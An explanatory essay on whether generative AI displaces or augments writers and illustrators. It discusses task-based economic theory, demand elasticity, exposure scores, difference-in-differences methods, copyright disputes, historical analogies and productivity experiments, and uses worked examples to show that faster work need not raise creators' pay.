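# Generative AI and the work of writers and illustrators: displacement, augmentation, and how the framing shapes evidence and policy

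## What do "displacement" and "augmentation" mean for a writer or an illustrator?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video in response to an instruction. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from very large bodies of text and can then write new prose. Image generators learn from pictures and produce new ones. Much of what these systems produce resembles what writers and illustrators sell, including advertising copy, magazine articles, book covers and novels. People disagree about what this means for those who make a living from such work. Some describe AI as a competitor to creative workers (the *substitute framing*), while others describe it as a tool for them, like a word processor or a drawing tablet (the *tool framing*).

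In economic terms, *displacement* is a fall in the amount of paid human work, or in its pay, because AI does what clients and employers used to pay people to do. *Augmentation* is a rise in what a worker can produce or earn because the worker uses AI. The same tool can cause both in the same year. For example, it may help a novelist write more in a day while reducing the number of people who can make a living writing novels.

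Economists use stricter terms. They call AI a *substitute* for a kind of labour if cheaper AI lowers demand for that labour, and a *complement* if cheaper AI raises it. Because these definitions depend on demand and not on who operates the software, an image generator can be a substitute for illustrators' labour even if an illustrator uses it every day and finds it indispensable.

### How the money arrives

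A staff copywriter or an in-house artist at a games company earns a wage. Freelancers mostly work on commission, making text or images to a client's brief for an agreed fee. A licence is permission to use existing work. A client might pay to use a picture on one magazine cover or in a year's advertising, while the illustrator keeps the copyright and can license the picture again. Royalties are a share of sales, such as the percentage a novelist earns on each copy. Publishers often pay an advance and then keep the royalties until these have covered it. Many artists also hold a job outside their art.

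Displacement takes different forms depending on how writers and illustrators earn their income. When AI takes over a salaried copywriter's work, the employer can abolish the job, and the loss shows up in employment statistics. A freelance illustrator whose work is taken over gets fewer commissions, or the same commissions at lower fees, but remains an illustrator. Someone who earns a living by licensing existing pictures sells fewer licences. A novelist's royalties can fall if readers spend their money and time on other books, even though no publisher has replaced the novelist with AI.

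Payroll data cover little beyond salaried work. The US government's survey of pay by occupation uses a sample of about 1.1 million workplaces. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages Technical Note*, the sample comes from state unemployment insurance files and the survey excludes the self-employed. The Bureau's *Craft and Fine Artists* reports that self-employed people held 58 per cent of the 53,400 jobs in 2025 in the category that includes illustrators, and its *Writers and Authors* describes many writers as self-employed. The median wage of $55,290 for craft and fine artists therefore covers only the minority who are employees. If a freelancer loses half her commissions, the median wage does not change, because the survey excludes her, and neither does the job count, because she still has a job.

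### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation usually analyze tasks rather than jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) sets out an influential version of this approach. An illustrator's tasks include reading the brief, finding references, sketching, producing the final artwork, revising it after client comments, and sending the invoice. People do some of the tasks in an economy and machines do others, and new technology changes which tasks each does.

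When machines take over tasks that people used to do, the resulting loss of work is called the *displacement effect*. A magazine that uses AI to generate its small decorative drawings no longer pays anyone to draw them. Automation also makes the product cheaper, so buyers want more of it or have money left for other things. This raises demand for the tasks that people still perform, which is the *productivity effect*. The magazine might use its savings to run more illustrated features, each with an opening picture by a human artist. Technology can also create new tasks in which people have the advantage, and the resulting increase in demand for labour is the *reinstatement effect*.

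The arithmetic is short. What an industry pays its workers equals its value added, V (its sales minus what it buys in from other firms), multiplied by labour's share of that value, s:

wage bill = s × V

Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that automation always lowers labour's share of value added, and may lower demand for labour even as it raises productivity. New tasks always raise both. A hypothetical design studio, for example, has value added of £100,000, of which £60,000 goes to the people who work there. If automation cuts their share from 60 to 45 per cent, and cheaper images attract enough custom to raise value added by a fifth, the wage bill falls by a tenth to £54,000 even though the studio produces more. Value added would have to grow by a third for the wage bill to recover. Theory alone does not show whether demand for labour will rise or fall. According to *AI and jobs*, a review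 of the field by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), the outcome depends on how strongly consumers respond to higher productivity, how much of the work the technology automates, and whether new tasks emerge.

Economists do not agree on what "augment" means. Wiles and Horton (2024), in *Early insights into the labor market effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, use "augmentation" only for the creation of new tasks and jobs, and treat faster work as a separate productivity effect. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, call a technology "labour-augmenting" if it makes workers more effective at tasks they already do, which is close to the ordinary sense of the word. They class the effect of such tools on earnings as ambiguous, because workers who produce more may drive down the price of what they produce.

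Which tasks a machine takes over also matters. Acemoglu and colleagues point to Hollywood screenwriters, who welcomed word processors but resisted AI, most visibly in their 2023 strike. Both technologies automate part of a writer's work, but studios pay screenwriters for their skill at constructing stories. Word processors leave that skill as scarce as before, while AI could make it less scarce and lower what studios pay for it. An illustrator could make the same distinction between software that cleans up a scanned drawing and software that draws the figure.

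A tool can also spread a skill to people who lacked it, as when someone who draws poorly becomes able to supply a publishable image. Acemoglu and colleagues call such technology "expertise-levelling" and expect it to help newcomers, though it may reduce the pay of established workers. The economist Gans objects in *wtf is pro worker ai* that education does the same. Mass literacy ended the premium once earned by the few who could read and write, yet nobody concludes that schooling is bad for workers. He adds that a tool's consequences are hard to classify in advance. This is a good argument against ranking technologies as good or bad for workers in general, but it doesn't refute the prediction about established workers. Gans accepts that their incomes may fall, which is what matters to an illustrator with twenty years' practice.

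### Four levels at which the words can be true

A claim that AI augments or displaces human work may be about a task, a worker, an occupation or a market. Evidence may support the claim at one level and contradict it at another.

For a single task, such as a cover sketch, augmentation means that a person finishes it faster or better with AI, and displacement means that AI does it with no person involved. For an individual worker, the relevant measures are output and income over a month or a year. For an occupation, they are the total hours of illustration that clients pay for, the rates, and the number of people who share the work. The market includes every image that buyers obtain, even those made without an illustrator, so it can grow while the occupation that used to supply it shrinks.

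Most of the confusion comes from applying findings about one worker to a whole occupation. Wiles and Horton caution that the early experiments on AI and productivity show what happens to an individual who starts using AI while others in the market do not. Suppose an image takes an illustrator 10 hours at £40 an hour, so the client pays £400. An AI tool halves the time. The first illustrator to adopt it can keep charging £400 and earn £80 an hour. Once all her competitors have the tool too, the price may fall to £200, and she is back at £40 an hour, producing two images in the time one used to take. Whether she can still sell all her hours depends on how many more images people want at £200 than at £400.

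The *price elasticity of demand*, e, measures this: it is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. If e stays constant along the way, the quantity sold is proportional to the price raised to the power −e. Halving the price then multiplies the number of images by 0.5^(−e). Each image needs half as many hours as before, so total paid hours change by the factor

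0.5 × 0.5^(−e) = 0.5^(1−e)

The table below shows the results for a trade that began with 1,000 images and 10,000 paid hours a year. In the last column, 30 per cent of buyers also stop hiring illustrators and make their own images.

| Elasticity (e) | Images sold | Paid hours | Change in hours | Change in hours if 30% of buyers leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,414 | 7,071 | × 0.71 | × 0.49 |
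| 1 | 2,000 | 10,000 | × 1.00 | × 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 2,828 | 14,142 | × 1.41 | × 0.99 |

In the top row, before anyone leaves the occupation, the tool halves the time a task takes, so each illustrator can produce twice as much in an hour. Buyers obtain 41 per cent more images, but that increase in demand is too small to use up the time saved, so the occupation loses 29 per cent of its paid hours. An observer who timed the task would correctly report augmentation, and one who added up the occupation's hours would correctly report displacement.

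An elasticity above 1 reverses the result for the occupation. Wiles and Horton cite work by the economist James Bessen showing that employment can grow even when each unit needs less labour, if consumers buy enough more as prices fall. Illustration probably has both kinds of demand. A monthly magazine needs twelve covers a year at almost any price, while an online shop with thousands of unillustrated products might order pictures for all of them if pictures were cheap.

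The same technology that makes illustrators faster can also let clients do without them. At an elasticity of 1.5, illustrators' paid hours would grow by a factor of 1.41 if every buyer stayed. If 30 per cent of buyers leave, that factor falls to 0.99 (1.41 × 0.7), so paid hours barely change. This assumes that those who leave would have bought as much, on average, as those who stay. The images that the buyers who leave make for themselves are still part of the market, but they provide no paid hours for illustrators.

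The example makes two assumptions that do not hold in real markets. The first is that clients get the whole benefit of the time saved. If illustrators could instead keep the price at £400 and sell as many images as before, they would earn the same total income in half the hours, and a count of hours alone would miss that their income had not fallen. The second is that the rate stays at £40. If the tool lets newcomers compete, they will share the available hours with established illustrators and may pull the rate down, so pay per person can fall even where total hours rise.

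### What an exposure score measures

Many forecasts about AI and work start from *exposure*, an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) gives the most widely used definition. It counts a task as exposed if access to an LLM, or to a system built on one, would at least halve the time a person needs for it, with no loss of quality that the recipient would notice or care about. Human raters and GPT-4 applied this rule to the tasks and work activities in O*NET, a US government database of occupations.

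Each task received one of three labels. E0 means no exposure, E1 means that a chatbot alone could halve the time, and E2 means that halving the time would require further software built on top of the LLM. The researchers' preferred score, β, counts E1 tasks in full and E2 tasks at half weight:

β = share of tasks labelled E1 + 0.5 × share labelled E2

Writers and Authors scored 82.5 per cent on the human ratings, among the highest of all occupations. The rule counts image generators as additional software, so a drawing task that only an image generator could speed up adds half as much to the score as a writing task that a chatbot could speed up.

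Eloundou and colleagues state that the measure does not distinguish labour-augmenting from labour-displacing effects. The invented illustrator's work, for example, went from 10 hours to 5, which exactly meets the threshold, but the paid hours in her trade could then fall by 29 per cent or rise by 41 per cent. A high score for writers therefore means that AI could change much of their work, but it does not show whether they would gain or lose by it. The score also varies with the model used. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication with three newer models in which average exposure differed 3.6-fold from one model to another.

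### Separating AI from everything else

Measuring what AI has done, rather than what it could do, requires a comparison. If clients post fewer writing jobs after the release of ChatGPT, the cause may be AI, a weak economy or a cut in advertising budgets. To separate these causes, economists use *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in a group that AI affects with the change over the same period in a group that it affects less. They have applied it in particular to job posts on freelance platforms.

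Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform carries 100 posts a month for writing and 100 for manual work before an AI tool appears. A year later there are 95 for writing and 120 for manual work. Had writing grown as manual work did, it would also have reached 120. It stands at 95, and 95 ÷ 120 is 0.79, a relative fall of 21 per cent. The absolute fall is 5 per cent. (Subtracting one change from the other gives a gap of 25 points, which is the same finding measured against the original 100 posts instead of the expected 120.)

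Both percentages are correct, but they measure different things. The 5 per cent is the change in the amount of work on offer to writers compared with last year. The 21 per cent is an estimate of how much less work there is than there would have been without the AI tool. It does not mean that a fifth of last year's posts have vanished.

The larger figure also depends on the assumption that writing and manual posts would have grown at the same rate without AI. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers check whether the two groups moved together in the months before the tool arrived. Even if they did, a later boom confined to manual work would inflate the estimate. The estimate would also be too high if clients saved money on writing and spent it on manual jobs, because AI would then have increased the number of manual posts used for comparison. If AI instead cut demand for both kinds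 of work by the same proportion, the method would show no effect.

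## What are the arguments for replacement and for assistance?

People who debate whether generative AI will replace or assist writers and illustrators usually agree that it can produce saleable text and pictures. They disagree about whether buyers still want work made by people, how much more buyers would purchase at lower prices, and which skills will stay scarce once anyone can generate a draft. Each side's argument rests on several premises, and a reader can accept some without the others.

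### The case for replacement

Creators' organisations make the argument for replacement most often. The Authors Guild's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement by the US writers' association, warns of AI-generated works that "compete with and displace" human ones and of a shrinking profession. In the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, 51 per cent of published novelists expect AI to eventually replace their work entirely. Some economists partly agree. Acemoglu and colleagues list illustrating, animating and writing among the tasks that AI seems likely to automate, and expect this to devalue the skills involved.

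The argument for replacement starts from the claim that AI output is good enough for many buyers. A shop that wants a picture for a blog post, for example, needs only an adequate one. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *The Turing Transformation*, judged that AI could already replace many human translators where the aim was only to communicate. Some buyers had also lowered their standards before AI arrived. Newton and Dhole (2023), in *Is AI Art Another Industrial Revolution in the Making?*, note that online publications had largely moved away from freelance artists, often to stock photographs and embedded social media posts, before a few of them tried image generators.

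AI companies answer that a chatbot does not replace a book. In OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in a copyright case brought by the Authors Guild and well-known novelists, the company's lawyers write that ChatGPT is "simply not a substitute" for reading the plaintiffs' books. This is probably true of any particular novel, since a reader who wants John Grisham's latest will not settle for a summary. But a reader who wants any legal thriller might settle for a generated one, and the argument does not address copywriting or illustration. The case also covers only models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini, which are well behind those now available.

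Replacement also requires that buyers pay for the work and not for its maker. Buyers of much commercial art never knew who made it. Newton and Dhole describe studios, some producing comic strips as early as the 1880s, in which one person sketched the outlines and others pencilled, inked and coloured. The signature might belong to an arbitrarily chosen worker or to an artist who did not exist. But they also cite evidence that suggests the maker matters to people. In two studies, most participants accepted AI images as art but hesitated to credit them to an "artist". And according to a 2012 report, the world market for artisans' goods had grown by more than 8 per cent a year since 2002, to over $32 billion.

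Neither finding is much reassurance to someone who illustrates packaging. People may be reluctant to call a machine an artist without being willing to pay a person more, and a premium for human work can last only where buyers can recognise it. The Authors Guild now offers a "Human Authored" certification, which suggests that readers can't reliably tell human writing from AI writing themselves.

Even if buyers accept AI work, human work need not shrink if the market grows fast enough, so those who predict replacement also argue that demand will not absorb the extra output. As the elasticity example showed, paid hours fall when buyers respond weakly to lower prices, and readers have limited time to read more. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) gives a counterexample from aviation. Jet engines greatly increased the passenger-miles a pilot could fly in an hour, but demand for air travel rose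 so much that airlines employed more pilots. That demand created jobs for pilots because every extra flight needed one, but an extra image can be generated without an illustrator. Brynjolfsson himself warns that the past pattern may not continue.

OpenAI adds that the plaintiffs still write and sell their books successfully, as they did before ChatGPT. But the plaintiffs include John Grisham, George R.R. Martin and Jodi Picoult, whose names sell books, so their sales are weak evidence of how a large number of new titles affects a first-time author.

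The last premise is that the models were trained on the work of the people they now compete with. The Authors Guild (2026), reporting on its own brief in the OpenAI case, quotes the claim that the models can displace authors "precisely because" OpenAI exploited their works. According to OpenAI, training extracts general statistical patterns of language and is not meant to reproduce anyone's expression. A simpler objection is that the source of a model's abilities does not determine how many writers it displaces, since a model trained entirely on licensed books could displace just as many.

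Defenders of the premise can reply that if creators' permission were required, they could refuse it or set a price that made the AI product more expensive. They can also point to imitation. *Can There be Art Without an Artist?* (Ghosh and Fossas, 2022) describes a Stable Diffusion user who published a list of artists whose styles the image generator could mimic. An illustrator who relies on a distinctive style for protection from cheap competition loses some of that protection when a model trained on her pictures can imitate it.

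### The case for assistance

OpenAI tells the court that people use ChatGPT to "empower human creativity". Some practitioners agree. *Dream Machine* (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026), a book from a collective of academics and media makers in north-west England, calls AI an "assistive instrument that amplifies human creativity".

The arguments usually start from the premise that AI does tasks rather than whole jobs. Brynjolfsson notes that reading mammograms is one of 27 tasks listed for radiologists, and reports that he and two colleagues examined 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that a machine working alone has to be right almost every time, while a tool that advises an expert can be useful even if it often errs, because the expert catches the mistakes.

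Both points are weaker for freelance creative work than for medicine. The count of 950 occupations predates ChatGPT, and an occupation can lose many of its paid hours long before AI can do all its tasks. Errors also matter little when a client can generate twenty pictures and discard nineteen. More importantly, a freelancer's client often buys the task that AI performs. An illustrator also reads briefs and sends invoices, but nobody hires her for that work, and it disappears along with the commission. The premise holds better for long projects such as picture books, which need the same characters on every page and an artist who can work with an editor for months.

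A related premise is that judgement, taste and accountability stay scarce. Woodbridge and O'Hare argue that the technical labour of drawing, lighting or editing (the "How") is becoming a utility, leaving only taste, intent and a willingness to take risks (the "Why") with commercial leverage. Someone also has to answer for a libel or a copied picture, and a publisher cannot pass that responsibility to a program.

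This argument may be right about what stays valuable, but few people may earn a living from it, because one art director with good taste can choose among thousands of generated images. Acemoglu and colleagues expect something similar in translation, where the best translators will probably keep high-stakes work such as diplomacy and books. They say automation commonly removes the less expert parts of an occupation and leaves fewer jobs, which are more specialised and better paid. The argument about judgement also implies that if execution becomes cheap and widely available, an illustrator who spent twenty years learning to draw can no longer charge for drawing itself. She may have acquired excellent judgement along the way, but it is less clear how her successors will acquire theirs if nobody pays beginners for routine work.

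Supporters of the tool framing also expect lower costs to bring new buyers. Newton and Dhole suggest that small businesses could afford pictures for their websites and marketing, and that people whose disabilities prevent them from drawing could make images. Agrawal and colleagues cite a study in which machine translation raised eBay sellers' exports by 17.5 per cent. These benefits are real, but they go mainly to people outside the trade, such as the exporters rather than the translators. In 2022 the image generator DALL·E cost $15 for 115 credits, or about 13 cents a request. Ghosh and Fossas object that such payments divert money from artists to software companies. New buyers help illustrators only if some of them later hire a person to make something they cannot generate.

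Finally, new kinds of work may appear. Acemoglu and colleagues, citing earlier research by Autor, report that more than six in ten US workers in 2018 were in occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. But they distinguish new work, which requires new expertise, from *more* work of a familiar kind. Amazon, for example, created over 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehousing and delivery, which paid little because the skills were easy to learn.

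Some of the new creative work may resemble work in Amazon's warehouses more than supporters hope. In *Against AI*, an open letter published by Literary Hub in June 2025, dozens of novelists, including Lauren Groff and Dennis Lehane, asked publishers not to turn copy-editors into monitors who correct an AI's copy-editing. Ghosh and Fossas describe a more attractive example, Helena Sarin, who trains image models on her own handmade art and uses the designs in her pottery. Her work requires skills that hardly anyone had before, but that does not mean many people could make a living from it.

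### Historical comparisons

Both sides appeal to history, and photography is a favourite example. Ghosh and Fossas, whose paper is largely critical of AI art, recall fears that the camera would destroy the market for fine art. Painting survived, and they consider AI "fundamentally no different" in this respect. But the survival of the art form did not protect everyone who made a living from it. Painters of miniature portraits, whose work photographs most directly replaced, lost most of their trade within a few decades, and some became photographers or coloured photographic prints by hand. The comparison also fails in two ways. Photographs looked different from paintings, so painters could still offer something that cameras couldn't, while image generators produce the same kind of file as digital illustrators. Image generators also rely on millions of existing images, which cameras did not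 need.

Desktop publishing is a closer match for commercial design. From the mid-1980s, software let one person at an ordinary computer set type and lay out a page. Typesetting, which had been a separate skilled trade, largely disappeared, while graphic design survived and took over its tasks. Illustrators may be in the typesetter's position, although people who cite this history as reassurance usually compare them to designers. Layout software did not make the designer's main skill, deciding how a page should look, any less scarce. But a program that produces the finished picture does the part of the work that clients pay an illustrator for.

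The comparison with file sharing worries musicians' and writers' groups. Politano (2026), in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, describes Napster, an early service on which users exchanged free copies of albums that sold for $15. The band Metallica and the record companies sued and won, and Napster went bankrupt, but copying continued elsewhere and the price of recorded music fell anyway. Streaming revenue has never matched CD sales at their peak, even before adjusting for inflation. Musicians came to treat recordings as advertising for concerts and merchandise, which supplied a growing share of their income.

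Much of this fits, because in both cases a technology spread faster than the law could respond, and creators had little control over how others used their work. But a pirated Metallica album still carried the band's name and could lead a listener to buy a concert ticket. A generated novel or picture doesn't credit the people whose work went into the training data, so it wins them no new admirers. Most writers and illustrators also have no equivalent of touring income. A few can sell talks, classes or original drawings, but copywriters have no fans to sell them to.

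Newton and Dhole prefer to compare generative AI to the Industrial Revolution, when factories replaced most independent shoemakers and weavers while some skilled metal and textile trades survived. Their comparison is consistent with both large losses and a lasting premium for handmade goods, but it cannot show how many illustrators that premium would support.

### Rejecting the choice

Some economists think companies and governments can still decide whether AI replaces or assists people, so asking which it does treats an open choice as fixed. Brynjolfsson distinguishes machines that imitate what people already do from machines that augment them by letting them do things they never could. He argues that imitation makes workers easier to replace and weakens their bargaining power, while augmentation keeps them indispensable, so they can insist on a share of the gains. The "Turing trap" in his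 title is a situation in which wealth and power are concentrated among the machines' owners and everyone else has lost the means to change this.

He thinks the incentives favour imitation. Researchers like to copy a human ability because they know it is possible, and managers find it easier to swap a machine into an existing task than to reorganise the business. Acemoglu and colleagues agree that the market will produce too little technology that makes workers' expertise more valuable. They add that some firms automate to weaken their workers' bargaining position, even when this does not raise productivity. Newton and Dhole retell an example from Chicago in the 1880s, where the manufacturer Cyrus McCormick installed moulding machines to defeat his skilled workers' union, although the machines were no cheaper than the workers. Acemoglu and colleagues propose, among other measures, taxing labour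 and software more evenly and giving workers a say in how employers use AI.

Critics doubt that anyone can steer technology so precisely. Gans sees a contradiction in the aim, since a tool that spreads a skill also makes it less scarce. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), a blog post from a free-market think tank, argues that the effects on jobs depend on millions of business decisions, not on a plan made in Washington. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) calls the distinction between automation and augmentation "conceptually vague" and argues that the real problem is an economic system that concentrates the wealth automation creates.

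For writing, a tool's design has less effect on whether it replaces or assists workers than Brynjolfsson suggests. The same chatbot can help a novelist with a draft and save a company from paying a copywriter. Decisions about how to use the tools probably matter more, such as whether a publisher keeps its cover artists and on what terms.

Agrawal and colleagues reject the choice for another reason: technology that automates one worker's tasks augments another worker. They describe a British landscaper who wrote poorly. His mentor used OpenAI's technology to turn his rough notes into polished emails to clients. AI removed an obstacle to his work, but it somewhat hurt people who are paid to write clearly.

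Their formal model illustrates the trade-off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a job combines an hour of writing with an hour of selling, and that one person in three can write well. That person does the whole job and earns up to 1.0, while the other two earn 0.6 each elsewhere. If AI takes over the writing, all three can spend both hours selling. Splitting the job between person and machine wastes a quarter of the output, so each produces 2 × 0.75 = 1.5. The AI costs 40 per cent of this, leaving 0.9, which each person earns if employers compete for workers. Total earnings rise from 2.2 to 2.7, but the writer earns a tenth less.

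The overall gain depends on many people lacking the skill, and on AI companies not charging enough to absorb the gain themselves, which Agrawal and colleagues admit is an open question. Taxi driving suggests what can happen when technology opens an occupation to more people. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that the number of US taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose from about 289,000 in 2000 to 780,000 in 2018, as navigation and ride-hailing apps made local knowledge unnecessary. Over the same period, drivers' average income fell from 67 to 55 per cent of the economy-wide average.

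Writers and illustrators can have conflicting interests. A self-published novelist who generates a cover with AI saves the fee an illustrator would have earned. The novelists who signed the letter in Literary Hub seem to have recognized this, because they asked publishers not to use AI "built on the stolen work of artists" to design any part of a book.

That phrase belongs to a third position, which holds that the central wrong is appropriation, meaning that companies took creators' work without permission or payment and built products from it. On this view, the wrong would remain even if no writer lost income. The *Open letter* published by ARIA, the Australian recording industry's trade body, and signed by more than 4,000 people and organisations, calls creators' work "the fuel that powers the AI economy". Acemoglu and colleagues use the term "expertise theft", which they also apply to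 employers who train AI on their own staff's work. They do not regard all training as theft, but they reject the idea that creators should receive nothing.

People who hold this position need not oppose the tools, because they can consistently use a tool and want its maker to pay for the creative work it uses. In *AG Submits Guidance for National AI Action Plan*, the Authors Guild calls for "mutually beneficial partnerships" between technology companies and creative professionals, and it regards licensing as the way forward. Woodbridge and O'Hare note both that 86 per cent of creators in a survey by the software company Adobe used generative AI, and that 88 per cent of those who answered a British government consultation through the online portal wanted AI companies to license the work they use. Neither figure is a fair measure of opinion, since Adobe sells AI tools and people with strong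 views are more likely to answer a consultation.

Appropriation and replacement call for different remedies, and addressing one complaint can leave the other unresolved. NPR's *Authors petition publishers to curtail their use of AI* (2025) reports that many book contracts now include clauses to keep the text out of AI training. Rioghnach Robinson, one of the novelists behind the open letter, welcomed these clauses but still feared that publishers would produce their own AI-generated books or replace editorial staff. Simon & Schuster, the only publisher to respond before NPR's deadline, said it was protecting its authors' intellectual property but made no promise about generated books or jobs. Licensing has the same limit. It would pay the people whose work trained a model, but a client could still use that model in place of an illustrator, including one who started work too recently to have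 any pictures in the training data.

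## Do the tools make writers and artists more productive, and who keeps the gain?

The best evidence that AI assists writers and illustrators comes from experiments that measure how fast people work and how others rate the results. Most of these experiments show gains. Few researchers have tracked earnings, and those who have find little sign that faster workers earn more.

### The early experiments

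In the best-known experiment, run in January and February 2023, Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes each, such as a press release or a delicate email (*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). About a quarter were marketers or grant writers, and the rest were managers, consultants, data analysts and human resources staff. Between the two tasks, a randomly chosen half got access to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5. They spent an average of 17 minutes on the second task, compared with 27 for the others. Professionals from the same occupations, who did not know which texts involved AI, graded the ChatGPT group's work 18 per cent higher. People who had done badly on the first task improved most, while those who had done well kept their high grades and saved about ten minutes.

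Participants who used ChatGPT did very little of the writing themselves. A third said they had submitted its first answer unedited. Those who edited spent an average of 3.3 minutes on the text after pasting it in, and longer editing did not bring higher grades. ChatGPT users scored no better than raw ChatGPT output. People often cite this experiment as evidence of augmentation, but it also suggests that a client could have used ChatGPT directly instead of hiring a writer. Noy and Zhang say it is not obvious which reading is right. They also note that the tasks suited ChatGPT because each called for fairly generic prose and no specialist knowledge or precise facts.

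In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people, not selected for any creative background, to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, another could ask GPT-4 for a three-sentence idea, and a third could ask for up to five. A separate panel of 600 readers rated the stories. Stories from the third group scored 8.1 per cent higher for novelty than those from people who worked alone, and 9 per cent higher for usefulness, a measure that included how likely a publisher would be to develop the story into a book. The benefit went mainly to people with low scores on a short creativity test. People with high scores wrote equally good stories with or without AI.

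The AI-assisted stories were also more alike. Doshi and Hauser used software to score how close each story's content was to the average for its group. Access to AI ideas brought stories closer to that average by about a tenth of the range of scores among unaided stories. The shift is modest, but they compare the situation to a social dilemma because each writer does better by using the tool while writers as a group produce a narrower range of stories.

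Most longer-term evidence on artists comes from an art-sharing website. In *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, Zhou and Lee (2024) analyzed more than 4 million works and used difference-in-differences to compare some 5,800 known adopters of image generators with other members. The average adopter posted about 7 extra works in the month of adoption and 15 extra in the next. The gain then fell and settled at about 25 per cent. By the sixth month, the share of views that led viewers to mark a work as a favourite had risen from 2 to 3 per cent. Adopters' visual styles converged. The subjects of their pictures also became more alike on average, though the most unusual subjects became more unusual.

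Neither result measures income, since members posted their work without being paid and a favourite doesn't mean that anyone bought it. The artists also chose when to adopt AI, so a burst of enthusiasm could have led them both to try it and to post more. Zhou and Lee tested for this, and their results held.

*Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI* (Zhou, Lee and Gu, 2025), a follow-up study, helps explain the novelty findings. It tracked 31,076 artists on an online platform to December 2023. Artists who adopted generative AI produced more highly novel works in total because they produced more works, but a smaller proportion of their work was novel. Zhou and colleagues found no further benefit from combining human and machine ideas.

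### What newer models changed

Later experiments have given AI more of the work. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, recruited 2,234 people to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Each worked either with another person or with an AI agent that could chat, edit the text and generate pictures. The teams made 11,024 advertisements. People with an AI partner produced 50 per cent more advertisements each, with better text, while pairs of people produced better images. The AI teams' advertisements were also more alike. Ju and Aral then ran the advertisements on the social network X, where they appeared almost 5 million times, and those from the two kinds of team performed about equally well overall. The agent generated its pictures with DALL-E 3, which OpenAI released in 2023, so the result for images is weak evidence about current generators.

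Because the AI took the place of a human colleague, the 50 per cent figure can be read as a gain in productivity per person or as a loss of jobs. If two people working together make 10 advertisements each, they make 20 in all, while one person with an AI partner makes 15. A company that replaced one of the pair with AI would get three-quarters of the advertisements for half the labour, and the person replaced would be out of work.

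Newer systems can also write well enough to impress professionals. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), writers compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which, and came to prefer the AI's once a model was trained further on high-quality books. Many of the 21 writers interviewed afterwards said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing. Noy and Zhang's participants added nothing measurable to AI drafts of generic business prose, and these findings make it less certain how much a skilled writer adds to a draft of literary fiction.

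Language models' prose has improved, but their stories have not become more varied. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared stories from ten models with human stories from an online forum and found that the models' stories were consistently more similar to one another than the human stories were. Telling the models what to avoid or making their word choices more random did little to increase variety. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) reports that 88.3 per cent of 20,000 stories from four current models contained at least one of the same 11 words, and that more than half featured a lighthouse.

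These studies tested models writing alone, mostly from simple requests. According to *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026), newer models' chapters were not notably more varied than older models' when the prompt simply asked for the first chapter of a literary novel. Detailed instructions, including an invented biography for the author, cut average similarity between chapters from 0.68 to 0.58, on a scale where 1 means identical. A novelist who brings her own plot and characters probably avoids much of this sameness, but she also saves less time.

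How a skilled person uses the tool matters too. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe an experiment in which the more skilled creatives produced worse work when they relied heavily on AI as a "ghostwriter", staying too close to its suggestions. Established professionals may therefore gain speed but not quality, while beginners gain both and become closer competitors.

### Why faster work need not pay more

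Suppose two copywriters each write six articles a week and spend five hours on each. One charges £30 an hour and the other £150 an article, so both earn £900 for 30 hours' work. A tool then cuts the time per article to three hours, roughly the saving in Noy and Zhang's experiment. The table shows each writer's weekly earnings, depending on whether clients order more articles and whether the fee per article stays at £150.

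| Situation | Articles | Hours | Paid by the hour | Paid by the piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 6 | 30 | £900 | £900 |
| With AI, same orders, same fee | 6 | 18 | £540 | £900 |
| With AI, more orders, same fee | 10 | 30 | £900 | £1,500 |
| With AI, same orders, fee cut to £90 | 6 | 18 | £540 | £540 |
| With AI, more orders, fee cut to £90 | 10 | 30 | £900 | £900 |

The hourly writer loses £360 a week when she becomes faster, and her clients keep the whole gain. To recover that income, she would have to find four more orders or persuade clients to pay £50 an hour. The piece-rate writer keeps the gain as long as his fee stays the same. He can work 12 fewer hours or, if he finds enough orders, earn £600 more. Once the fee falls to £90, he is in the same position as the hourly writer and must sell ten articles to earn what he used to earn from six.

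Competition can push the fee down once rivals have the same tool, as in the earlier example of the illustrator. Clients may also want faster work for the same fee, paying £150 as before but expecting the article tomorrow instead of next week. The writer's income is then unchanged, but he has less control over his time and can no longer charge extra for a rush job. He also can't count on more orders. Noy and Zhang suggest that demand for programming could grow greatly if it became cheaper, but they are less sure about advertising and corporate communication.

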